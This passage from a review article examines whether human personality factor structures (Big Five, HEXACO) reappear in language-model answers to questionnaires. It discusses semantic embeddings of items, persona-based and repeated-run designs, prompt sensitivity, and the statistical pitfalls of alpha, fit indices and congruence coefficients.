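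The choice of algorithm also affects the results. K-means puts each word in exactly one group, so it can't show that "sociable" belongs partly to extraversion and partly to agreeableness. It is also designed to find separate clusters, but a dimension can exist without them, just as people's heights vary without falling into separate groups. Peabody and Goldberg's ring of extraversion and agreeableness pairs has no clear groups either, so k-means might have trouble recovering extraversion even from human data.

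Bouguettaya and Stuart report that other embedding models and clustering methods made little difference, which suggests that their particular model did not cause the result. A component analysis of the same embeddings would show whether the clustering step did. Until someone does this analysis, their result is better evidence against k-means as a way to find traits than against trait structure in language.

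### From single words to whole questionnaires

The same approach works for statements. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) presents a free package for the statistics language R that estimates a questionnaire's factors from its wording. The user enters the items, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector. The package then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors and factor-analyses the cosines as if they were correlations. It can also flag near-duplicate items and draft a shorter version of the test before anyone has answered it.

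Yanitski and Westbury extracted factors from the meanings of 50 Big Five statements in the International Personality Item Pool, ten for each trait, and compared these factors with those from 874,434 people's answers. Of five criteria for the number of factors, two indicated five factors, two indicated six and one indicated two. With five factors, the best congruences with the human factors were 0.92 for openness, 0.84 for conscientiousness, 0.80 for neuroticism, 0.64 for extraversion and 0.52 for agreeableness.

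This almost reverses Cutler and Condon's result, in which agreeableness did best and neuroticism and openness barely appeared. A likely reason is the choice of items, which affects factors computed from text just as it affects factors computed from ratings. Few common adjectives describe emotional stability, but this questionnaire has as many statements about neuroticism as about any other trait, including two that describe mood swings in slightly different words.

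The method's main weakness is its handling of opposites. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" had a similarity of 0.63. On average, oppositely keyed statements for the same trait had a similarity of 0.58, about the same as statements for different traits (0.57), although people's answers to the oppositely keyed statements correlated at −0.34. One factor consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four traits. The items seem to have little in common except that they describe the absence of something.

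A different kind of model, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, correctly scored the first pair at −1.00. Over all pairs, its scores correlated at 0.56 with the correlations in people's answers, compared with 0.46 for the embeddings. Embeddings therefore probably understate how much of the pattern in people's answers someone could predict just by reading the items.

A correlation of 0.46 means that similarity in wording accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how strongly pairs of answers correlate. That figure may overstate the role of wording, because the items are public and the embedding model may have learned which trait each belongs to from published lists in its training text.

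Yanitski and Westbury also review an earlier study by Feraco and Toffalini, which suggests that agreement between a test's wording and people's answers is more informative than disagreement. Feraco and Toffalini fitted confirmatory models both to the wording of a character-strengths test and to 31,697 people's answers. Every model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the models that didn't fit the wording. A researcher can therefore use the wording to support a proposed structure, but a poor fit to the wording isn't enough reason to abandon one.

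Some correlations come from the people answering rather than the words. Kojima and colleagues studied 145 psychiatric symptoms and found that insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the text. The descriptions are not alike, and the symptoms probably occur together because they share bodily causes. An analysis of text alone would miss such a connection unless enough people had written about it.

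Text also contains no scores for individual people. None of the 1,024 rows in Cutler and Condon's table represents a person, so the table can't show who is talkative or how much people differ. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) uses embeddings to shorten questionnaires but still tests the short versions on people's answers, because items with similar meanings can differ in reliability and in what they predict.

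### A factor structure without the traits

If part of the factor structure comes from the meanings of the items, a language model can reproduce that part without having the traits. If a prompt leads a model to agree that it is talkative, the meanings of the words alone can lead it to deny that it is reserved. Over many prompts, its answers will correlate roughly as the meanings of the items imply, and a factor analysis may find something like extraversion, even if the model has no lasting tendency to talk more or less. Human-like factors in a model's answers are therefore weak evidence that it has human-like traits.

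The same is partly true of people, since they also know what the words mean. Cutler and Condon go further and conclude that most of the signal raters share is semantic. They distinguish this from Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder's argument in the 1970s that ratings mainly reflect the rater's ideas about which words go together, not the person being rated. Cutler and Condon argue that the lexical hypothesis predicts a match between language and ratings, because people developed the vocabulary to describe real differences between people.

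Their comparison can't settle which view is right. The two tables could agree because raters follow the meanings of words, or because writers have noticed that kind people are often generous and have described them that way. Word meanings and writers' observations would both affect which words the model predicts for the blanks.

The correlations were also much stronger in the model's table, where they averaged 0.25, ignoring sign, compared with 0.09 in the ratings. Cutler and Condon describe the looser pattern in the ratings as noise, but add that it probably comes from personality itself. A talkative person who is also timid weakens the correlation between "talkative" and "bold", and personality tests are meant to detect such people.

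For human traits, psychologists also have evidence that doesn't follow from word meanings, such as heritability. Researchers would need comparable evidence to show that a language model has traits.

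## Whether human personality factors reappear in model answers

A more direct way to look for traits in a language model is to give it a personality questionnaire and check whether its answers form the same factors as people's answers. Many researchers skip this check and compare average scores instead, which shows little, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale, so a model that answered "3" to every item would look fairly human. A human-like set of factors is harder to produce by accident. But a factor analysis needs many differing rows of data, and it isn't obvious what a row should be for a language model.

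### What counts as a respondent

In a human study, each row of data represents one person. The simplest substitute is to give one model the same questionnaire many times and treat each run as a respondent. These runs differ only because the model chooses its answers partly at random, and they don't differ much. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each took the BFI 20 times. Their trait scores had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39 across runs, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 across people. A factor in such data would describe fluctuations in one model's answers, like a factor computed from one person's repeated tests.

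If each item has its own prompt, even random fluctuations between runs can't form a factor. Within a run, the model's random choice for "is talkative" is independent of its choice for "is reserved". The true correlations between items are therefore zero, however extraverted the model's answers are on average. Trait scores still vary a little from run to run. For example, the average of nine independent items, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a standard deviation of 0.5/√9 ≈ 0.17. If the model sees the whole questionnaire at once, its answers can correlate, but perhaps only because its earlier answers influence its later ones.

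More often, researchers create the rows of data by telling one model to play many different characters as it answers. A factor then describes how the model distinguishes these characters. This depends on what the model has learned about people and what the researchers wrote in the prompts, not on how it answers without a character.

In a panel of different models, each row of data is a separately trained model, and a factor would describe how the models differ from one another. This is the closest parallel to a human study, but there are far fewer models than people, and many have similar training data. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), 56 models differed mainly in response bias, whereas 20,993 people differed mainly in the traits being measured.

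### Structure across people and within one person

The choice of rows would matter less if the same factors had to appear in all three cases, but they don't. Suppose $x_{pt}$ is the list of answers that person $p$ gives on occasion $t$. We can split it into the person's usual answers and a departure from them on that occasion:

$$x_{pt} = \mu_p + d_{pt}$$

If each person's departures average out to zero, the covariances over all the rows also split into two parts:

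$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu) + \mathrm{Cov}(d)$$

The first part describes differences between people, and the second describes how the average person changes over time. Neither mathematically determines the other. For example, hard-working people might be calmer than others, while each of them feels most anxious in the weeks when they work hardest. Hard work and anxiety would then correlate negatively across people and positively within each person.

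If one language model always gave the highest possible answers on extraversion and another always gave the lowest, extraversion would be the biggest difference between them. But repeated runs of either model would show no variation in extraversion, and so no extraversion factor. Failing to find the Big Five in repeated runs of one model therefore doesn't show that models don't differ on these traits. Finding the Big Five among the characters one model plays wouldn't show that different models vary on them, either.

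### Consistent scores from fifty biographies

Serapio-García and colleagues used persona prompts to produce the main result suggesting that human personality factors reappear in model answers. They tested 18 models and built the rows of data from 50 short biographies and 25 combinations of wording. Each model took the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales for related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

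The criteria for a valid measurement were fairly strict. Alpha and two other measures of consistency had to reach 0.70 for every trait. Scores for the same trait on the two personality tests had to correlate at 0.60 or more, and this correlation had to exceed those between different traits by an average of at least 0.40. The scores also had to relate to the 11 other scales much as they do in people. For instance, more agreeable characters should be less aggressive.

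| Model | Further training to follow instructions | Correlation for the same trait | Average gap from correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

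Models without instruction training failed in every family. This may be weak evidence about their personalities, because a model that doesn't follow a request to answer as someone who works in an animal shelter produces no meaningful differences for the researchers to analyse. Among the instruction-trained models, larger ones generally did better. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores also correlated sensibly with the other scales. For example, its more conscientious characters valued achievement more, with a correlation of 0.74.

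Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the average correlation between different traits, which is 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.42 for GPT-4o. In John and colleagues' comparison of three questionnaires given to Berkeley students, it was 0.19. So the traits were less separate in even the best models' answers than in the students', although the two studies used partly different tests.

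None of these criteria tests whether the items form five factors, because each starts from items that the test's developers had already sorted into traits. Serapio-García and colleagues considered a conventional factor analysis inappropriate, partly because they had reused the same biographies so often. If the wording of the prompts had no effect, the table would contain only 50 different rows, each repeated 25 times, and the correlation matrix for 300 items could have at most 49 positive eigenvalues.

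The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". In the data from Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded at 0.30 or more on the expected factor. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the figure was below 45%. This suggests a partly human structure in the best models, but some of the researchers' choices favoured this result. They extracted five factors because they expected five, and they chose the rotation that gave the most interpretable results. Some of the factors also matched their traits poorly. For GPT-4o, scores on the extraversion factor correlated at only 0.41 with ordinary extraversion scores.

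### Testing the items directly

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) mainly examined item structure in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 100 personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. They extracted five principal components from the answers and applied varimax rotation.

In human data, this procedure gives five clear blocks of loadings. The twelve items for one trait load on one component, and the reverse-keyed items have the opposite sign. None of the three models produced this pattern, whether it saw the items one at a time or all in one conversation. GPT-4 came closest, since its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at least partly had opposite signs. (In a separate experiment, all three models tended to agree with statements whatever they said.)

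Sühr and colleagues also fitted confirmatory factor models. The table shows the results when the language model was given all the items in one conversation. The last three columns give the CFI, for which 0.95 is the usual standard.

| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait, fitted separately | Three facets per trait, fitted separately | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
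| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit for all five traits, so anyone choosing a model by alpha alone would have picked the one with the worst fit. People's answers also miss the 0.95 standard for fit, so it is better to compare models with people than with the standard. GPT-4 does well in that comparison when the analysis takes one trait at a time, but falls behind when the analysis has to distinguish between traits or facets. For example, extraversion in the BFI-2 has facets for sociability, assertiveness and energy. Allowing for such facets improved the fit for people but worsened it for GPT-4, apparently because its answers didn't divide along those lines.

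The comparison is imperfect because the human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire, a 50-item set of Big Five markers, and the models' figures rest on only 100 rows. With so few rows, each of the 1,770 correlations between items has a random error of roughly 0.1, which by itself lowers the fit. Groups of 100 people would have been a fairer benchmark. Still, errors of that size are unlikely to hide the blocks completely, because human loadings are several times larger.

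#### Biographies and demographic profiles

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) reported less favourable results in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*. They gave the BFI and eight related scales to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two kinds of persona. The first kind was a set of 150 generic self-descriptions of four or five sentences each, and the second was a set of 1,000 profiles of real people from a large BBC survey, with facts such as age, sex, occupation and number of children.

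With the generic descriptions, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.70 on all 13 scales. Its factor loadings were close to the human ones for all five traits except neuroticism, where all but one fell below 0.40. The traits correlated with one another much more strongly than they do in people.

The demographic profiles gave worse results. Only three scales reached 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and four for GPT-4. The software couldn't estimate the five-factor model for GPT-4, probably because the traits overlapped so much. This is not very surprising, since someone's age and occupation reveal little about their personality. On average, the trait scores differed from the real person's by more than 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

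Petrov and colleagues measured fit with the incremental fit index, which resembles the CFI. It was 0.75 for people, about 0.65 for both models with generic descriptions, and 0.57 for GPT-3.5 with demographic profiles. GPT-3.5 with demographic profiles had an RMSEA of 0.06, the same as people, even though most of its loadings were below 0.50. Fischer and Karl's warning about fit measures applies here. When items hardly correlate, the RMSEA can look good even if the factor model is wrong, because there are few large correlations to predict incorrectly.

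#### Four hundred runs without personas

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used repeated runs instead of personas. They collected 401 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, varying the temperature between runs to make the answers differ. Each prompt contained the HEXACO-60 and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. For comparison, 365 people in the UK answered the same questions.

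Most of the planned analyses failed. One version of GPT-4 gave identical answers to some items in every run, which left its correlation matrix incomplete, so the researchers had to exclude that version. For the other two models, the items on dark traits had too little in common to justify a factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory factor analysis for GPT-3.5 produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and the one for GPT-4 did not converge. The model's fit to the human data was mediocre, with a CFI of 0.75.

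An exploratory analysis produced factors for the two remaining models, but they made little sense. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait those items were about. GPT-4 also had two small factors with only honesty-humility or emotionality items. Peereboom and colleagues collected another 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures to check whether the varying temperature had caused these results, but they still found no sensible structure.

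Peereboom and colleagues conclude that these traits may not exist in the models at all, but their design can't support that conclusion. As the previous examples show, repeated runs of one model needn't have the structure found across people. They acknowledge that the method wouldn't work if a model is more like an individual than a population, but argue that even then honesty-humility should correlate negatively with the dark traits, as it does in people. For GPT-3.5, all four correlations were about +0.4. But correlations within one individual can have either sign, as in the example of hard work and anxiety. The study does show that researchers can't interpret differences between these runs as differences in human traits.

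### How both kinds of result can be right

Petrov and colleagues found favourable and unfavourable results in the same data. When GPT-4 was given generic descriptions, its trait scores were consistent and related sensibly to other scales, while its answers to individual items fitted the five-factor model worse than people's answers did. So the disagreement can't come only from differences between models or questionnaires.

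This is partly because averaging many items hides how weak each one is. Suppose that all the items for one trait, in both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, correlate at 0.20 with one another. Each item's loading is then √0.20 = 0.45, too low for Fischer and Karl's rule of thumb. But the IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait, so its alpha is 0.94. The BFI has about nine, which gives an alpha of 0.69. Scores on the two tests then correlate at √(0.94 × 0.69) = 0.81, well above the 0.60 that Serapio-García and colleagues required. Human personality tests also rely on averaging, so this isn't a trick. But it means a model can pass on trait scores even when its item loadings are low.

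Sühr and colleagues suggest two further reasons why their results differ from those for PaLM. The 300-item test may work better than the BFI-2, or PaLM may have been better at imitating a varied group of people.

The contents of the prompts probably matter even more. A biography of someone who works in an animal shelter lets a model infer kindness, while Peereboom and colleagues' prompts didn't describe a person. The human pattern tends to return when the prompt contains information about traits. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles, and its answers were more internally consistent than human answers.

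In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), researchers gave several models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked the models to answer nine other questionnaires as each person would, on subjects such as anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The paper reports that the correlations between scales in the models' answers closely followed the human pattern, with an R² above 0.88. Some of this agreement was built in, because the differences between the simulated people came from real people's answers. But the researchers didn't tell the models how anxiety relates to self-compassion, so the models probably got much of that from what they had learned about people.

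This also suggests that human-like factors, when they appear in persona data, are evidence that the model knows which traits go together in people and can apply this knowledge consistently to a character. For example, in Mercer and colleagues' population of persona agents, conscientiousness scores from adjectives and from a HEXACO questionnaire correlated at 0.93 in absolute value. A novelist who can write convincing introverts and extraverts has similar knowledge, and we wouldn't infer the novelist's own personality from the characters' answers.

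### Results with newer models

Most of these item-level tests used versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 from 2023 and early 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. In the largest recent test, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) audited 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The questionnaires were about work rather than personality, so the audit tests whether models can reproduce a human factor structure in general, not whether they reproduce the Big Five.

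The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees. Each model answered in Lithuanian as 100 of these employees, each described by a profile of 11 facts such as age, role and sector. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė extracted three factors from each questionnaire, paired each model's factors with the most similar human ones, and computed Tucker's congruence coefficient. They then shuffled the item labels on the model's loadings 500 times and repeated the comparison to see how much congruence arises by chance.

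| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The models clearly reproduced the human factors for work performance. All 30 models for which the analysis reached a solution did better than chance. Comparison with shuffled loadings weakens the result for work engagement, which otherwise looks even better. One model had a congruence of 0.856, just above the usual threshold of 0.85. More than 5% of its shuffled versions scored at least as high, so loadings attached to the wrong items can pass the threshold.

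The formula for congruence shows how this can happen. Suppose the loadings on two factors have the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, but are otherwise unrelated. With many items, their congruence is then close to

$$\phi \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

Two unrelated sets of loadings will have a congruence coefficient of about 0.80 if all the loadings are positive, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Unlike a correlation, the coefficient doesn't subtract the mean, so two factors can look similar just because most of their items load in the same direction. Choosing the best match among several factors raises the coefficient further.

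The problem should be smaller for a clean Big Five questionnaire. If 12 of 60 items load at 0.6 on a factor and the other 48 load at zero, shuffling the items gives an average congruence of only about 0.20, before any search for the best match. If all 60 items instead had the same positive loading in a model's answers, the congruence with that factor would be 0.45 in any order. So the risk of a misleading match grows when a model's answers mostly reflect one general factor.

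In the audit, an average of 67% of the models' subscale pairs failed a standard test of whether two subscales measure different things, compared with 33% in the human data. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was higher than in the human sample in 79% of cases, while answers to individual items varied only about half as much. Sühr and colleagues and Petrov and colleagues had found a similar combination of high consistency and poorly separated dimensions in much older models. One older problem has become less serious, since forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked.

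The audit also compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates random answers with the same distributions and correlations as an existing sample. Fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, the copula scored 0.82 on the audit's overall measure of similarity to the human data. The best language model scored 0.81, and the 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89. The copula had an advantage because it used human answers to the same questions, and the models weren't given those answers. But it contains no representation of work or people, so a method can reproduce human correlations without one.

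Recent evidence from a personality questionnaire is more encouraging. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's BFI answers with those of their digital twins, which are model runs prompted with information about each person. One of its tests groups the items by how they correlate and checks whether the groups are the same for people and twins, a form of configural invariance. The open-weight models Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b passed whether the prompt contained demographic information, data from experiments on biases in judgement, or both. DeepSeek V4-Flash passed with both, but with only one of the two it passed only after the researchers removed an openness item.

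Qwen 3.5 Plus did worse. With demographic information, the researchers had to remove eight reverse-keyed items for agreeableness and conscientiousness, among others. The model failed the test with the experimental data alone.

GPT-4 had failed with demographic profiles in Petrov and colleagues' study, so newer models have probably improved. But the newer test is also easier, because it doesn't count the size of the loadings and the researchers could drop items that didn't fit. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated answers with those of 111 Italian students and still recommend caution. They argue that synthetic answers must also reproduce how much people vary and how their traits relate to one another.

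## How prompts and persona sets change the factors

Some of the newer models in the last comparison grouped the items as people do with one kind of prompt but not with another. A new prompt can shift a questionnaire's scores, change the order of the respondents (such as which of two models comes out as more extraverted), or change how the items correlate, and therefore the factors. Most studies measure only one or two of these three effects.

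Each change can happen without the others. Raising every answer equally, for example, shifts the scores but leaves the rank order and the correlations unchanged. The correlations can also change while the average score stays the same, so stable averages are no evidence of stable factors. Suppose four personas rate "is talkative" at 1, 2, 4 and 5 and have the same scores on "is reserved" after recoding, so that the two items correlate perfectly. If another prompt changes the recoded scores to 4, 1, 5 and 2, the average extraversion score is still 3, but the correlation is 0 and the two items no longer share a factor.

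### Scores and rank orders under different prompts

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case for stability. The researchers gave the BFI to four models in 2,500 ways, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label for the answer options and two orders of the options. Across these settings, GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people. When the researchers compared the average for each single choice, such as French, with the average for all the other settings, only 7 of the 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points. They also repeated the test every two weeks for about four months and found no change that they could attribute to model updates.

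These averages can hide problems that arise only when certain settings are combined. Of the 2,500 profiles, 77 lay far from the rest, and nearly all 77 came from Arabic or Chinese prompts with numbered options in descending order. A standard deviation of 0.3 across settings is small compared with the differences between people, but models may differ much less than people do. If the models' true scores also had a standard deviation of 0.3 and each model took the test in a randomly chosen setting, half the variance in the measured scores would come from the settings.

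Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took three instructions from earlier studies, all of which ask how well a statement describes the model, and used each of them to give ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a 300-item Big Five test. These are the extraversion scores:

| Model | Lettered options | Numbered options | Rating from 1 to 5 |
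|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.23 | 2.93 | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.98 | 2.68 | 4.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.71 | 2.87 | 2.37 |

Both the models' scores and their rank order changed with the format. ChatGPT was the most extraverted of the four models with lettered options and the third most extraverted with the plain rating. Agreeableness was its lowest trait score in the first column's format and its highest in the last. When the researchers reversed the numbers in the plain rating, so that 5 meant "agree" instead of "disagree", Llama 2 7B's extraversion rose from 2.37 to 4.70. The order of the options barely affects human results, according to the studies that Gupta and colleagues cite.

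ChatGPT's scores on all five traits, including neuroticism, fell from each column to the next. That looks more like a change in how it used the answer scale than a change in personality.

Huang and colleagues included all three of these instructions in their own test, so the choice of instructions can't explain the disagreement. But they always explained what each option meant and showed the model about twenty items at a time, which may have made its use of the scale more consistent. They also averaged over hundreds of settings, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared single prompts, which is closer to what someone does when they run a test once with one prompt.

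Part of the dispute is only about what counts as stable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) put the questions in 250 random orders and found that answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. They call this persistent instability. Huang and colleagues called a similar figure satisfactory, but for whole trait scores, which normally vary less than single answers. Surprisingly, reasoning before answering usually made the answers more variable, which Tosato and colleagues attribute to the model producing a different justification on each run.

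#### The language of the test

Changing the language of a questionnaire affects scores on some traits more than others. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. These shifts varied in size between models, and switching language could raise one of a model's scores and lower another, so researchers can't correct for language by adding the same constant to every score.

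Enough of each model's profile remained in the Chinese answers for a classifier trained on the English answers to recognise the model. The classifier was up to 78% accurate at identifying which of the nine models had given a set of Chinese answers, compared with 11% for guessing.

Language also affected which questions the models answered. Even after five attempts, Shao and colleagues got no usable answer to 17% of the items in English and 9% in Chinese. The gaps were concentrated in certain traits, with about a quarter of the answers missing on Big Five extraversion and fewer than 4% on social dominance. Two extraversion scores from the same model can therefore be based on different items.

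None of these four studies tested whether the factors changed. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) looked at correlations directly. GPT-4o answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, with the questions in different orders. Yuan concludes that a persona's average tendencies and its pattern of correlations are separate components, and that the pattern depends on how the questions are presented.

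### Where the correlations between personas come from

When the respondents are personas, a simple model shows what the correlations consist of. Let $a_p$ be a list of numbers that codes the facts in persona $p$'s description, such as occupation, age and good or bad qualities. Suppose each fact moves the answer to each item by a fixed amount, and collect these amounts in a table $B$. The answers are then

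$$x_p = B a_p + e_p$$

where $e_p$ is whatever the facts don't explain. If this remainder is unrelated to the facts, the covariances between items are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = B\,\mathrm{Cov}(a)\,B' + \mathrm{Cov}(e)$$

The language model determines $B$. Whoever writes the personas, which may be the same language model, determines $\mathrm{Cov}(a)$ by choosing which facts vary and which of them vary together. If the personas differ in only one fact, the first term can produce only one factor, however many items the test has.

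Stereotypes enter through both terms. Suppose a set of 80 personas contains 30 quiet, careful software engineers and 30 talkative, careless entertainers. The other 20 are split evenly between talkative, careful personas and quiet, careless ones. Across the set, talkativeness and carefulness correlate at −0.5, so a factor analysis of the answers may combine high extraversion and low conscientiousness in one factor. Adding 40 more personas, split evenly between the last two types, brings the correlation to 0 without changing the language model. If the biographies mention only occupations, the model may add the engineers' quietness itself, which puts the stereotype in $B$.

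### 310 agents and 1,710 adjectives

The most detailed example is a version of the 2004 study behind HEXACO that used simulated agents. Mercer and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, had GPT-4 write biographies for 310 agents, with occupations matched to the 2021 census of England and Wales. Each biography gave a name, an age, an occupation, hobbies, two good qualities and one bad one. One agent was a patient and kind pet carer who sometimes manipulated people for the animals' benefit. GPT-4 then answered as each agent. It rated how accurately each of about 1,710 adjectives described the agent and explained every rating.

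The researchers had to drop seven adjectives, including "homicidal" and "sadistic", because all the agents gave the same answer to each. They ipsatised the remaining answers, as in the human study, and used promax, a rotation that lets factors correlate. The table lists the factors with the researchers' labels and alphas.

| Solution | Variance explained | Factors and their alphas |
|---|---|---|
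| Five factors | 19.54% | Introversion 0.95, assertiveness −0.56, dishonesty 0.94, unconventionality 0.15, provincial −0.39 |
| Six factors | 19.71% | Dishonesty 0.94, introversion 0.97, unconventionality −0.20, dominance −0.47, disagreeableness 0.91, provincial −0.42 |
| Ten factors | 22.51% | Dishonesty 0.94, disagreeableness 0.93, introversion 0.96, unconscientiousness 0.45, unheroic 0.68, unscholarly 0.33, gendered emotionality 0.55, unsentimentality 0.79, insensitivity 0.86, unartistic 0.79 |

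The factors account for about as much variance as the human ones did, but they are different factors. The five-factor and six-factor solutions have no satisfactory counterpart to conscientiousness or emotionality, which both appeared only in the seven-factor solution. The ratings were also more uniform than people's, with loadings up to 0.91 in the six-factor solution, compared with 0.66 in the human study.

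Mercer and colleagues probably got negative alphas because they didn't recode the adjectives with negative loadings. They attribute the negative values to badly grouped adjectives instead. In the five-factor solution, the leading words for introversion and dishonesty all load in the same direction, and these factors have high alphas. The other three factors have leading words that load in both directions. Assertiveness, for example, has "forceful" at 0.69 and "placid" at −0.75. If ten items, five in each direction, all correlate at 0.5 apart from the sign, their alpha is 0.91 with recoding. Without it, the average correlation is slightly negative and alpha is −1.11. This matters because the researchers preferred the ten-factor solution for its high average alpha, 0.73. Without recoding, factors with two well-represented poles get low alphas, so the average is a poor guide to the number of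 factors.

The overlap with the human factors was weak. The researchers compared the 30 leading adjectives on each factor with the human lists, using a weighted Jaccard similarity. Ignoring the weights, this is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so two lists of 30 words with five in common score 5/55 = 0.09. The best match in any of the three solutions scored 0.17. The test is strict because it treats "sly" and "sneaky" as different words. On a measure based on word embeddings, eight of the ten factors resembled a HEXACO dimension, although three of the eight resembled the same one, emotionality.

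One of those three factors reflects the sex given in each agent's biography. Its leading adjectives are "womanly", "gentlemanlike", "feminine" and "masculine", and it mainly separates the agents that GPT-4 had written as women from those it had written as men. The agents treated these words as labels for a sex rather than as descriptions of manner. Nearly all of the 200 male agents, for example, rejected both "ladylike" and "unladylike".

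#### The same biographies in other models

Mercer and colleagues also had GPT-4 and three other models answer a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire as the agents, using the same biographies. They correlated the answers with the agents' scores on GPT-4's adjective factors. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4, 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.71 for Phi-4 and 0.22 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

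This is a test of rank order. Three of the four models largely agreed on which agents were more honest or more introverted, so those differences come from the biographies, or from a way of reading them that those models share, rather than from one model's personality. Only GPT-4 rated the adjectives, so the test doesn't show whether the other models would have produced the same ten factors as GPT-4.

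### Different personas, different factors

Mercer and colleagues repeated the adjective study with a second population, for which they asked GPT-4 to give a "profession" instead of an "occupation". This produced a narrow sample of mostly professional people, including 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs. The number of adjectives to which every agent gave the same answer rose from 7 to 44, among them "dishonest", "deceitful" and "unethical". The solution with the highest average alpha, 0.66, had eight factors, and none of them resembled honesty-humility.

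The researchers attribute the loss to one line of the biographies, in which GPT-4 had given the professionals mild faults, such as struggling with work-life balance. They obtained a wider range of faults for the census population, and dishonesty came out as the first factor in both the six- and ten-factor solutions. The two populations also had different jobs, so the faults may not fully explain the difference. But a similar lack of variation is probably why no honesty factor appeared among Peabody and Goldberg's students.

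Other factors appeared in both populations of agents. Of the 30 leading adjectives for introversion, 26 were the same in both, as were 19 of the 30 for unconscientiousness. The two populations resembled each other more than either resembled people.

The format of a biography can also create correlations. An agent with exactly one bad quality is unlikely to be both manipulative and lazy. If each agent had one of five equally common faults, any two faults would correlate at −0.25 across the population, regardless of which traits the model associates with each other.

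de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, varied the personas more systematically. GPT-4 wrote five sets of 2,000 short descriptions. One set came from a plain request and two from requests for realistic people. Another used the vocabulary of the Big Five, and the last consisted of film characters such as Indiana Jones. GPT-4 then filled in a ten-item version of the BFI for each persona ten times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

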